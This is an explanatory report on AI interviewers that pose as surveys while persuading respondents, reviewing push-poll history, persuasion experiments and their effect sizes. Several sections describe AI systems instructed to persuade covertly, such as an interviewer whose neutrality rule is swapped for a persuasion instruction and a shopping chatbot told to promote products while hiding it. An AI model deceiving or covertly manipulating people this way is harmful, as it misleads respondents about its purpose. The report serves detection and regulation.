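# AI interviews that persuade while posing as surveys or research: how to estimate the risk, detect the practice and regulate it

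## What a push poll is and what AI interviewers change

A push poll is mass political persuasion disguised as an opinion poll. The caller asks a question or two whose wording contains an accusation against a candidate or cause, and the sponsor makes little or no use of the answers. For most of its history, push polling required teams of human callers. In the last few years, survey firms and universities have begun to test AI interviewers, which ask people questions by voice or text and choose follow-ups based on their answers. These systems are built on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write the next reply in a conversation, and they can also argue for a position. A disguised AI interview is one that a sponsor presents as a survey or research but uses to change what the respondent thinks or does.

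### Push polls, message tests and sugging

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, classes push polls as political telemarketing, not polling. Its statement, issued in 2007 and last revised in 2015, describes them as calls "disguised as research that aim to persuade large numbers of voters". The Insights Association, which represents the American market research industry, also objects to calling them polls and prefers "deceptive persuasion calls". They usually rely on leading questions, whose wording suggests an answer or slips in a claim. Ballotpedia's *Push polling* gives an example from 2013, when an unknown polling group asked South Carolina voters what they would think of Elizabeth Colbert Busch, a candidate for Congress, if she had done jail time, though there were no reports that she had.

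A poll can ask hostile questions and still be legitimate research. In message testing, a sample of people hear arguments for or against something so that the sponsor can learn which ones work, and AAPOR accepts this as real research even when the tone is that of an attack advertisement. Message tests and push polls differ in whom the sponsor wants to reach. A pollster testing a message interviews several hundred people in full to find out how the wider electorate would respond. The sponsor of a push poll wants to persuade the people called, so the calls go to as many voters as possible and usually last a minute or so.

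Saletan (2000), in *Push Me, Poll You*, called the distinction between push polls and message tests a sham, because campaigns pay for message tests to find out which accusations will turn voters away from an opponent, and then put those accusations on television. That is a fair description of the motive, but a message test with 300 interviews can directly move at most 300 people. Saletan also granted that a push poll is more dishonest, since the caller does not care about the reply.

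Like push polls, sugging and frugging are disguised as research, but sugging is meant to sell and frugging to raise funds. AAPOR's code forbids all three by ruling out sales, fundraising and political campaigning "under the guise of conducting research". Its statement applies the same standard to automated calls as to live ones.

### The calls about John McCain in South Carolina

The best-known American case dates from February 2000, when Senator John McCain and Governor George W. Bush were competing for the Republican presidential nomination. A woman at a McCain rally in South Carolina said a caller had told her 14-year-old son that McCain was a cheat, a liar and a fraud. McCain accused Bush of push polling. Bush denied it, his campaign released its telephone scripts, and his spokesman accused McCain of the same thing, according to *Bush, McCain spar over accusations of unfair polling*.

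Reporters established little, and what they found fits a message test, though an ugly one. The Los Angeles Times' *No Clear Signs Back Up McCain's Claims of Bush 'Push Poll'*, published a few days before the primary, confirmed that the Bush campaign had paid for a survey with slanted questions, some of which distorted McCain's record. One asked about McCain's support for "the largest tax increase in United States history", in the wording Saletan quotes. The campaign and its polling firm said that only 300 voters heard these questions, and the newspaper found no clear sign of a larger number. McCain's spokesman spoke of hundreds of calls but could supply only six names. Reporters reached three of the six: two had heard the questions in the released script, and one had heard nothing negative. A fourth, Suzette Latsko, had written down her questions, which also closely matched the script. The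 New Republic reported that when Latsko asked who was calling, the caller named the firm that worked for Bush.

The evidence is weaker for the calls that made the episode famous. Ballotpedia recounts that callers asked South Carolinians whether they would be more or less likely to vote for McCain if they knew that he had fathered an illegitimate black child. The claim was false; the McCains had adopted a daughter from Bangladesh. Ballotpedia cites The Nation's *Dirty Tricks, South Carolina and John McCain* (2008), which was published eight years after the event and blames Bush's strategist Karl Rove. Dick Bennett, a pollster, told Vanity Fair that the push polling was "blanket coverage", so heavy that it disrupted the work of Bennett's own firm.

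The coverage from 2000 is more cautious. The Christian Science Monitor's *In-Your-Ear Politics* described the evidence of smear calls as mounting but anecdotal. The Los Angeles Times article does not mention the question about a child, though it came out too early to cover the last days of the campaign. According to *'Push-polling' throws McCain off track*, Bush claimed that impostors were calling voters in his campaign's name and cursing at them. On the day of the primary, Salon (2000) doubted that anyone would ever prove collusion with the Bush campaign. So the hostile survey is on record, but the evidence for the smear calls consists of recollections and reports. Even with human callers, a published script and the national press in the state, the number of smear calls and their sponsor remain unknown.

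### How an AI interviewer works

An AI telephone interviewer repeats the same steps each time the respondent speaks. In the system that Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Telephone Surveying*, speech recognition turns the respondent's words into text, a language model generates a reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into speech. Interviews by web chat or text message need only the language model, because the conversation is already in text.

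Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, published the code for a chat version, so anyone can see how the middle step works. At every turn, the model receives written instructions that the respondent never sees, followed by the whole conversation so far, and writes the next question. The program adds that question and the respondent's answer to the log, sends everything back to the model, and repeats this until the model outputs a code that ends the chat. The researchers get a transcript, which other software can sort and count.

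The instructions shape much of how an AI interviewer behaves. Geiecke and Jaravel's instructions give the model a role and an outline of the topic, and fix the first question so that every respondent starts the same way. The model must ask open questions, never suggest a possible answer, and convey that different views are welcome. It must also keep its instructions confidential, which is ordinary practice in honest research but would be just as useful in an interview designed to persuade.

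AI interviewers keep to a questionnaire fairly well. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviewed three studies of AI voice interviewers, none of which reported a system inventing questions or asking them out of order. Leybzon and colleagues had their system call 104 members of a paid panel with a survey of up to 123 questions. Seventy people answered. Of those, 29 hung up during the introduction, in which the system identified itself as an AI, and 30 finished the survey. An early version tended to record "liberal" as "somewhat liberal" without checking; the next version asked which the respondent meant. These are small trials with people who had already agreed to take surveys, and strangers may well be less patient.

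Accounts differ on whether respondents can tell that an interviewer is an AI. Key (2026) listened to Charlotte, a virtual interviewer made by the research company Prime Radiant, and describes it in *It's kind of like magic* as crisp, a little stiff and plainly artificial. Gallup researchers Marlar and Leon write in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing* that a respondent can now complete a whole interview without knowing that the interviewer is a machine, unless somebody tells them.

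### The same opening with a different instruction

An AI interviewer's neutrality depends on the operator's written instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel turned an interview about careers into one about housing, or about voting, by replacing one paragraph of the instructions and leaving the rest unchanged. The first question and the rule against leading the respondent are separate lines in the same document, so an operator could keep the question but replace the rule with an instruction to persuade. The respondent would see nothing unusual at the start.

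*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to measuring what such a change does. Its 616 participants, drawn to match the British population by sex and political affiliation, first rated on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Three groups then talked aloud for about ten minutes with a system running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For one group the system had no stance, for another it was instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and for the third that it had gone too far. A control group only recorded their own views. None of the instructions told the model to persuade anybody, yet participants' opinions moved toward whichever stance the system was given, and the pro-feminist stance had the larger effect. The experiment isolates the effect of the instruction, but it did not compare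 an open conversation with a disguised one.

The version without a stance also shifted people's views, towards feminism. Leaving persuasion out of the instructions is not enough to make an interviewer neutral, because the model has leanings from its training. Honest researchers could therefore shift opinion without meaning to. Frantzi and colleagues did not try strict interviewing rules like those of Geiecke and Jaravel, so it is unknown whether such rules would have prevented the shift.

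Respondents' impressions are a poor guide to whether an interview is slanted, because a slanted interview can still be pleasant. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people who knew they were talking to an AI rated it polite, clear and impartial. That was a genuine research interview, and the rating may have been deserved. But Frantzi and colleagues found that their system accommodated and flattered nearly everyone, whatever stance it took. This affected how people felt about the conversation but was not linked to how far their opinions moved.

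*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a commercial parallel, close to sugging, in which a chatbot influenced shoppers' choices even though it had instructions to hide that it was promoting products. In the shopping experiment, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot only listed those products first, compared with 40.7% when it was told to promote them and conceal that it was doing so. A shopping assistant is not a survey, however, and people may expect some salesmanship from it.

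### What changes when no person is calling

The first change is that long conversations cost less. Push polls were short because every extra minute added to human interviewers' wages. In 2000, Benjamin Page, a professor at Northwestern University, told the Los Angeles Times that a campaign that wanted to spread dirt could do so much faster without all the demographic questions in the Bush survey. That reasoning is weaker when ten more minutes of talk need no extra staff. Marlar and Leon note that the number of available interviewers no longer limits the volume of calls, and Gallup's pilots have already made more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the AI company Anthropic had a version of its Claude model interview 80,508 users in a single week, openly and for research.

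However, an AI caller can dial many voters without having many conversations. In 2024, a congressional campaign in Ohio tried one that called almost 1,000 voters in five minutes, and nearly all of them hung up within seconds, according to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024).

The larger change is that an AI interviewer can adapt to what the respondent says. The political analyst Stuart Rothenberg, whom Saletan quotes, wrote that a push poll has "little or no give-and-take between the caller and the respondent". An AI interview is mostly give-and-take. The interviewer can ask why someone supports a candidate and respond to the reason they give. Campaigns used to learn what moves voters from a few hundred interviews and then use it to persuade other people, but a disguised AI interviewer could do both with the same person in the same call. This also fits poorly with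 the definition of a push poll, because a push poller ignores the answers, while the AI interviewer uses them to guide its persuasion. The operator can then point to a full set of answers as proof that the survey was real.

Human callers are also potential witnesses. Someone hired to read a smear over the phone may refuse, or may call a newspaper. It is hard to know how often that restrained anyone. South Carolina offers only faint evidence of it. One caller gave Latsko the name of the firm, and another told a puzzled voter, "I just read the questions." Automated calls could already replace human callers without a language model, and the Los Angeles Times (2008) described some that posed as a poll in the same state eight years later. But a recording plays the same words to everyone, so one voter with a tape recorder can capture all of it. An AI interviewer may hold a different conversation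 with each person, and only the few people who run the system have the written instructions, which are the best proof of intent. Those people may also have a log of every word, which an investigator could demand.

### Whether it has happened

Searches of English-language news, mostly American, found no documented case of disguised AI interviews on a mass scale by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none took place, since a successful one would look like a survey. The closest practice is the use of campaign chatbots that text voters a question, gather their views and sometimes try to persuade them. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describe these bots, which speak for a candidate and do not pose as pollsters.

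Persuasion disguised as a survey deceives the people who answer it, and is easy to confuse with fabricated polling, which deceives the people who read the results. Fabrication caused two American polling scandals in 2026. In August, a firm named Median Strategies admitted that it had made up poll results, one of which the mayor of Los Angeles had already cited (Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet, *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys*, 2026). In October, another organisation confessed to fabricating most of its data (PBS News, *A company says its polls were fake. Here’s what happened*, 2026).

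A regulator or editor who meets a suspected case therefore has no precedent to compare it with. They need to know how large the risk is, measured in opinions changed and money spent, and which responses work among detection, disclosure, professional codes and law. Evidence on the size of the risk has to come from similar cases, beginning with how ordinary survey questions and human campaign calls affect the people who answer them.

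## Estimating how far questions and campaign calls change opinions

The persuasion effect of a conversation is the difference in opinion, in percentage points, between people who had it and comparable people who did not. If 50% of voters who received no call support a candidate, compared with 47% of similar voters who heard a push poll about that candidate, the push poll lowered support by three points. To measure this reliably, researchers have to choose at random who gets the call and later ask both groups the same question.

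No published field experiment appears to have measured how far a real push poll changes opinions. Such an experiment would be hard to run, since the sponsor would have little reason to cooperate and a university ethics board would probably refuse to let researchers spread a false accusation among thousands of voters. The nearest evidence comes from psychologists, who have tested the type of question push polls use in small and rather artificial experiments, and from political scientists, who have tested campaign calls, visits and mail on real voters. The campaigns that worked with the political scientists generally did not pose as pollsters.

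### Hypothetical questions in experiments

Push polls often phrase an accusation as a hypothetical question, as callers reportedly did with the question about McCain and an illegitimate child. In *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001) found across several experiments that such questions changed participants' later choices, even though they assert nothing. Participants could not prevent the questions from having "a substantial biasing effect on their behavior".

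*Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011), a Stanford business school article about Shiv's research, reports that in one of the experiments, questions like those in push polls lowered the percentage of participants who voted for the targeted candidate. It gives no figure for the size of the effect. Fitzsimons and Shiv also found that the more participants thought about a question, the more it swayed them, mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant to the choice. An interviewer who keeps asking "why?" gives people much more time to think than a one-minute push poll does.

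*Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Moore, Neal and colleagues, 2012) reported six follow-up studies. The first showed that a hypothetical question makes the specific good or bad information in it easier to bring to mind. The other five covered votes, legal judgments and consumer choices. The questions had more influence when they fitted people's existing beliefs and when people dwelt on them, and less when people were aware of the influence or time had passed.

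Medical News Today reports that the researchers asked one group whether learning of a politician's conviction for taking a bribe would make them less likely to vote for that politician, and 37% said it would. When another group considered a politician who had refused a bribe, 83% said they would be more likely to vote for that person. These figures don't measure persuasion, because the two groups answered different questions and the report gives no result for a group that heard neither.

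Asking people how a fact would change their vote can also be misleading. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how their attitudes changed often report their current attitude instead. Someone who already dislikes a candidate may say "less likely" even if the fact didn't change their opinion. Graham and Coppock got much less biased answers by asking respondents what they would have thought had they not known the information. An investigator who obtains a sponsor's results should therefore be wary of a column headed "less likely to vote for", which may be a poor measure of how many votes the questions changed.

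The experiment on jurors has a proper comparison group. Prospective jurors waiting to serve took part in a simulated jury selection, and some had to say whether they could stay impartial if the defendant turned out to be a gang member. In a hypothetical case, these jurors then gave more guilty verdicts and harsher sentences than jurors who had not seen the question.

Reports of this experiment conflict on whether a warning helps. Stanford GSB's article says that the questionnaire told jurors not to draw conclusions from the questions, and that the gang question influenced them anyway. According to the University of Alberta's *Hypothetically tweaking* (2011), jurors who were told that lawyers had written the question, and that it should not affect their judgment, were less likely to convict than jurors who received no warning. Medical News Today describes the warning in much the same way.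 These reports could all be right if it helped jurors to learn who wrote the question, since an instruction to ignore a question does not explain why somebody is asking it.

The samples were small. A reader's notes on the paper, posted to an online forum as *Priming with Hypothetical questions*, mention studies of 99 and 250 people. If researchers split the participants into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 20 percentage points either way with 99 people and about 12 with 250. Experiments of this size can reliably detect only very large effects, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they find. They are reasonable evidence that an "if" question can influence people, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a real one sways 1% of voters or 10%.

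### Why a question can work like an accusation

The proposed explanation has two parts, the first of which concerns memory. According to Stanford GSB's account, Shiv says that a stereotype usually has little effect on behaviour until something brings it to mind. For example, a voter who vaguely believes that politicians are corrupt may hear a question about a particular politician and a bribe. The question links the belief to that politician, and the voter remembers the link the next time they have to judge the politician.

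The second part concerns how voters guard against persuasion. People discount advertisements because they know they are being sold something. Moore says in the Alberta release that people do not think of hypothetical questions as influence tactics, and *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) reached a similar conclusion about plain questions on what people intend to do. Asking a question also protects the sponsor. Shiv points out that someone who asks a hypothetical question can reply that it was only a question, instead of having to defend an accusation.

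The part about defences has better support, because it predicts that awareness will weaken the effect, and the studies by Moore and colleagues found that it did. The part about memory is less settled. It implies that the influence should fade as people stop thinking about the claim, which also matches their results. But Moore suggests in the release that some people come to treat the supposition as fact, and a false belief could last longer. If the influence fades quickly, push polls are mainly a danger in the last days before a vote, but if they create false beliefs, they could do damage for months.

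### Questions about a person's own behaviour

Push polls are an extreme case, but even neutral questions may have some influence. When asking people about a behaviour changes that behaviour, psychologists call it the question-behaviour effect. If the effect were large, every honest poll would also influence voters.

The best-known political example is voter turnout. In 1987 Greenwald and colleagues published two experiments in which they telephoned students before the 1984 presidential election and asked them to predict whether they would register or vote. They concluded that the effect in the second experiment was "certainly large enough to alter the outcome of an election" (quoted in Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016, *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect*). Later, much larger tests found less support for this. In a field experiment with about 287,000 people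 during the 2008 presidential election, Nickerson and Rogers found that asking people to predict whether they would vote had no significant effect on turnout, but helping them make a plan for voting increased it.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show the same shrinkage. Spangenberg and colleagues combined 104 studies of behaviours ranging from voting and recycling to choosing cake over fruit salad, one of the outcomes Fitzsimons and Shiv measured. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) covered only randomised trials on health, with about 104,000 participants in all. The table puts the reviews on one scale by roughly converting their averages into percentage points for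 a behaviour that half of people would perform anyway.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, many behaviours | correlation of 0.137 | 14 points |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 published tests | 0.24 standard deviations | 12 points |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 health trials | 0.06 standard deviations | 3 points |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials only | 6 health trials | −0.02 standard deviations | −1 point |

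The last row deserves the most weight. In a preregistered trial, researchers publish their plan in advance, so they cannot later pick the outcome that looks best. The six preregistered trials, with about 59,000 participants in total, together showed no sign of an effect. The other 37 trials showed an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Miles and colleagues also found evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. They still think the effect is real, because it remained when they looked only at trials with a low risk of bias. These trials all concern health, however, so the drop from 12 or 14 points to three may be partly due to the subject.

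Some of the larger figures come from studies of students. Miles and colleagues found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations among students and 0.05 among everyone else, and Wood and colleagues also found larger effects in student samples. How the questions are asked may also matter. In Spangenberg and colleagues' review, questions asked on a computer had about twice the effect of questions asked by telephone. In the health trials, seven studies that used interviews had an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

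Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick criticised the analysis in a 2006 experiment on whether questions about vices encourage them. Fitzsimons, Block and Williams (2007) replied with further replications and stood by their warning. Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. Wood and colleagues found little support for the idea that questions work by bringing existing attitudes to mind. Spangenberg and colleagues found more support for the idea that people want to be consistent, and so feel uncomfortable if they say they will do the right thing and then fail to do it.

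That explanation fits voting or flossing much better than it fits a smear. A question about your own plans may prompt you to carry them out, but it gives you no new reason to dislike a candidate. Wood and colleagues found the largest effects for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable. So a neutral poll probably changes opinions very little, and any effect a push poll has must come mostly from the claim inside the question.

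### Campaign calls and visits near a general election

Field experiments on campaigns have led political scientists to doubt that one-off persuasion works well. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments with American voters and added nine of their own. Where possible, they estimated the effect per person reached, excluding those who never opened the door or picked up the phone.

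Campaign contact in the last two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman calculate that this amounts to one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or one in 175 at the most optimistic. Personal contact, meaning phone calls and doorstep visits, had an average effect of 0.58 points (interval −0.50 to 1.66).

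Their own experiments resemble a persuasive interview more closely than the word "canvassing" suggests. The canvassers came from Working America, which describes itself to voters as independent and in favour of an economy that works for working people. They gave their name and organisation, said "First a quick survey", and asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter preferred. They then returned to that issue and argued for the candidate the organisation supported. A disguised AI interviewer could use answers in much the same way, but these voters knew from the first sentence that an organisation had sent the canvasser.

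To measure the result, the organisation's research division had already enrolled voters in a separate online survey on dozens of subjects. Canvassers gave some of these voters the persuasive message and others a placebo conversation, and both groups later retook the survey. In the randomised experiments with results from the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the persuasive conversation had an average effect close to zero (−0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction).

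Kalla and Broockman give two reasons for these null results. By the end of a general election campaign, voters have already heard most of what a caller could tell them. They also know each candidate's party, which decides most voters' choice. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation changed many votes in other kinds of election. Voters were not worn out by visits either, since the vast majority in these races had received no other persuasive visit at home.

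Contact can also backfire. One of the trials that Kalla and Broockman pooled covered 56,000 Wisconsin voters in 2008. Canvassers asked about the voter's most important issue, then about the presidential race, and made the case for Barack Obama only to people who were undecided or leaning. The visits almost certainly did not raise support for Obama and may have lowered it. They also made infrequent voters less likely to answer a later telephone survey from an apparently unrelated firm.

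This loss of respondents makes persuasion harder to measure. If people annoyed by a call then refuse the follow-up survey, the researchers hear mainly from those who did not mind it and may overestimate how well it worked. The loss is also a harm in itself, which a count of changed votes would not include, because people who have had a persuasive visit may be harder for honest pollsters to reach. The Wisconsin voters had met a canvasser who openly represented an organisation. It is reasonable to suspect that a fake survey would put people off real ones even more, but this has not been tested directly.

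### Where campaigns do change votes

The average effect of zero applies to late contact in elections with party labels. On ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. That estimate comes mostly from experiments with mail.

In primaries the average effect was 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman call this a clear effect, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so its size is very uncertain. The best single example is the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. The estimate in the last week of the campaign was still nine points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. The 2000 contest between McCain and Bush in South Carolina was also a primary. Both were Republicans, so a smear could have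 swayed more voters there than in the November general election.

Early contact can also raise support in general elections, but the gains disappear. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points, or 3.2 without one study that conflicted with the others. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic candidate for Senate by about six points, but none of that gain remained by election day. The effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, faded within a week.

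Another exception, especially relevant to push polls, is that campaigns sometimes succeed when an opponent holds an unusually unpopular position and the campaign has worked hard to find voters who do not know about it and would object. Kalla and Broockman cite a mail experiment with an effect of 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). Its organisers first surveyed voters individually to identify the persuadable ones, but most voters do not answer such surveys, which limited the method's reach.

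When a campaign message has no measurable effect, the usual reason is that voters have already heard it. They can't have heard a scandal that the caller has just made up, so Kalla and Broockman's average may understate the effect of a vivid lie, particularly one that spreads too late or too quietly for the target to reply. A negative tone alone, however, seems to add nothing. Arceneaux and Nickerson worked with two real campaigns, randomly assigned voters to negative or positive messages, and found no difference in turnout or vote preference. The campaigns were willing to put their names to those messages, so the result leaves open whether lies would have a larger effect.

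Automated calls are closest in form to a cheap push poll, but there is little evidence on them. Kalla and Broockman's pool includes only one experiment with automated calls. It took place in a primary and found an effect of 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6.

### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, canvassers ask open questions, listen without judging, and encourage voters to talk about their own relevant experiences, whereas ordinary canvassers deliver an argument. Because the voter does much of the talking, deep canvassing is the closest human parallel to a persuasive AI interview.

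Broockman and Kalla, the same two researchers, tested the method in South Florida and published the results in 2016 as *Durably Reducing Transphobia*. After a single conversation of about ten minutes, voters showed less prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Most of the campaign effects described above disappeared well before three months.

The experiment shows that a short, respectful conversation can have a lasting effect on an attitude many people assumed to be fixed. The result is not a sound basis for forecasting effects in elections, because trained people held the conversations face to face and discussed feelings about a group of people, a topic on which most voters had probably not been hearing from two rival campaigns every day. It also provides very little evidence about scripted push polls. It is a better guide to what a longer, more attentive interview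 might achieve, and ten minutes is also about how long participants talked with the AI system in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment.

### A range for a scripted push poll

*When Push Comes to Poll* describes a typical call of this kind, in which the caller first asks which candidate the respondent prefers. Supporters of the sponsor's candidate go on a list for a reminder to vote, and only opponents and undecided voters hear the attack. Based on evidence from real elections, such a call probably persuades between zero and three of every hundred people who hear the attack, depending mostly on the kind of election.

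| Setting | Nearest field evidence, in points (95% interval) | Working range for a push poll |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | Calls and visits: 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 0 to 1, most likely near 0 |
| General election, months ahead | All contact, measured at once: 2.1 (−0.2 to 4.5) | 0 to 3, mostly gone by election day |
| Primary | Automated calls: 0.4 (−0.8 to 1.6); all contact: 4.5 (−1.4 to 10.4) | 0 to 3 |
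| Ballot measure | All contact: 3.2 (1.4 to 5.0) | 1 to 3 |

The figures in the last column are judgments. Their upper ends are deliberately lower than some of the averages beside them because the largest effects in primaries come from visits, and a minute on the phone is a weaker form of contact than a visit from a skilled canvasser. The laboratory experiments on hypothetical questions would suggest higher figures, but they were small, and their participants were not also hearing from the other side, as voters do in a real campaign.

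A suitable worst-case estimate is five points. That would cover a shocking false claim that reaches receptive voters just before a primary or local vote, and it lies within the interval for the mail experiment on unpopular positions. All of these figures apply to people who stay on the line long enough to hear the accusation, so anyone who hangs up sooner counts as zero.

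## Estimating what a conversation with an AI adds

A scripted push poll probably persuades between zero and three of every hundred people who hear its attack. The effects reported in experiments with AI systems are much larger, often ten points or more. Those figures call for caution because the experiments were run in online surveys with volunteers, usually paid, and mostly measured opinions within minutes of the conversation.

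"Points" also refers to two different measures. Some researchers asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, so a ten-point effect means the average rating moved by ten, which can happen without anyone changing sides. Others counted the people who supported a policy or intended to vote for a candidate, and only those counts are directly comparable with the results of campaign experiments.

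### The main experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. They involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated statements about one of 707 political issues. Most then chatted by text with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

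The average persuasive chat moved ratings by 9.4 points compared with the control group. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Chatting with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two American studies, but those were smaller.

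*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) measured how conversations with a model changed the way people said they would vote. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people each had a short chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Those who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump model (95% interval 1.8 to 4.4). The pro-Trump model raised Trump's support by 2.2 points (1.0 to 3.4). In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the same comparison gave effects of 6 to 10 points.

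These differences overstate what one side could gain, because the comparison group had just heard the case for the other candidate. Support rose by about 2 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5 for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre from before the chat to after it. The small American effects fit what Kalla and Broockman found in general elections. The American chats also made a candidate's own supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, but had no detectable effect on whether the other side's supporters said they would.

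*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertisements in two surveys, using seven models and a total of 19,145 participants. In the first survey, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others chatted with an AI that argued for the same policy, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the proportion of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the AI by 20.3.

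A technical fault replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers borrowed a figure from an earlier study, adjusted it for differences between the participants, and arrived at 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the AI. The AI was about 2.3 times as persuasive as an advertisement on the minimum wage and 1.5 times on the other issue, though the minimum wage ratio is less certain. In a later survey with newer models, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

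In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with skilled human persuaders. Across the first two studies, the AI moved ratings of British policies by 13.9 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved them by 6.9 points. Elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser, so the AI's advantage extended beyond rating scales to what people did with their money.

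| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 in the UK | No persuasive chat | 9.4 rating points | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | AI for the other candidate | 2.2 to 3.1 points of intended votes | Harris 3.0, Trump 0.0 after a month or more |
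| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | AI for the other candidate | 6.3 to 9.8 points of intended votes | No follow-up reported |
| Chen and colleagues, first survey | 12,988 | Unrelated video or blank page | 13.6 to 20.3 points of policy support | Not measured |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, opinion studies | 4,055 | Non-political AI chat | 12.9 rating points among those surveyed again | 1.9 after 5 to 10 months |

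### How long the effect lasts

Much of the effect disappears within weeks. In the UK study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months (interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable after about four and a half months, when participants received a new bonus.

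The American election results are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month. They calculated this by checking whether people whose preference moved during the chat still held the new preference later. This method can detect small lasting effects, but it relies on a correlation, so it loses the main benefit of random assignment. When they directly compared the two groups at follow-up, they found about a quarter of the original effect on candidate preference and could not rule out no effect. The effect on intended votes for Harris was still 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5), while the effect on votes for Trump had disappeared.

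The timing of a suspected campaign therefore matters to election officials. A conversation in the last week before a vote could keep much of its effect until polling day, but one held in the spring before a November election would probably keep about a seventh of its effect.

### What made the conversations persuasive

The best-supported explanation is that AI systems can give people a lot of relevant information very quickly. In the UK study, each model received one of eight sets of instructions. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to moral values produced a smaller effect than either. The models were generally more persuasive in conditions where they made more checkable claims.

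Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the AI with its replies limited to roughly human length and speed. It normally sent 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limit, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Because length, speed and number of claims changed together, the result doesn't show which mattered most.

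Other results suggest that facts are only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to provide information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts, which greatly reduced the effect of those arguing for Poilievre but made no clear difference for those arguing for Carney. A regulator should not assume that a conversation with few statistics is harmless.

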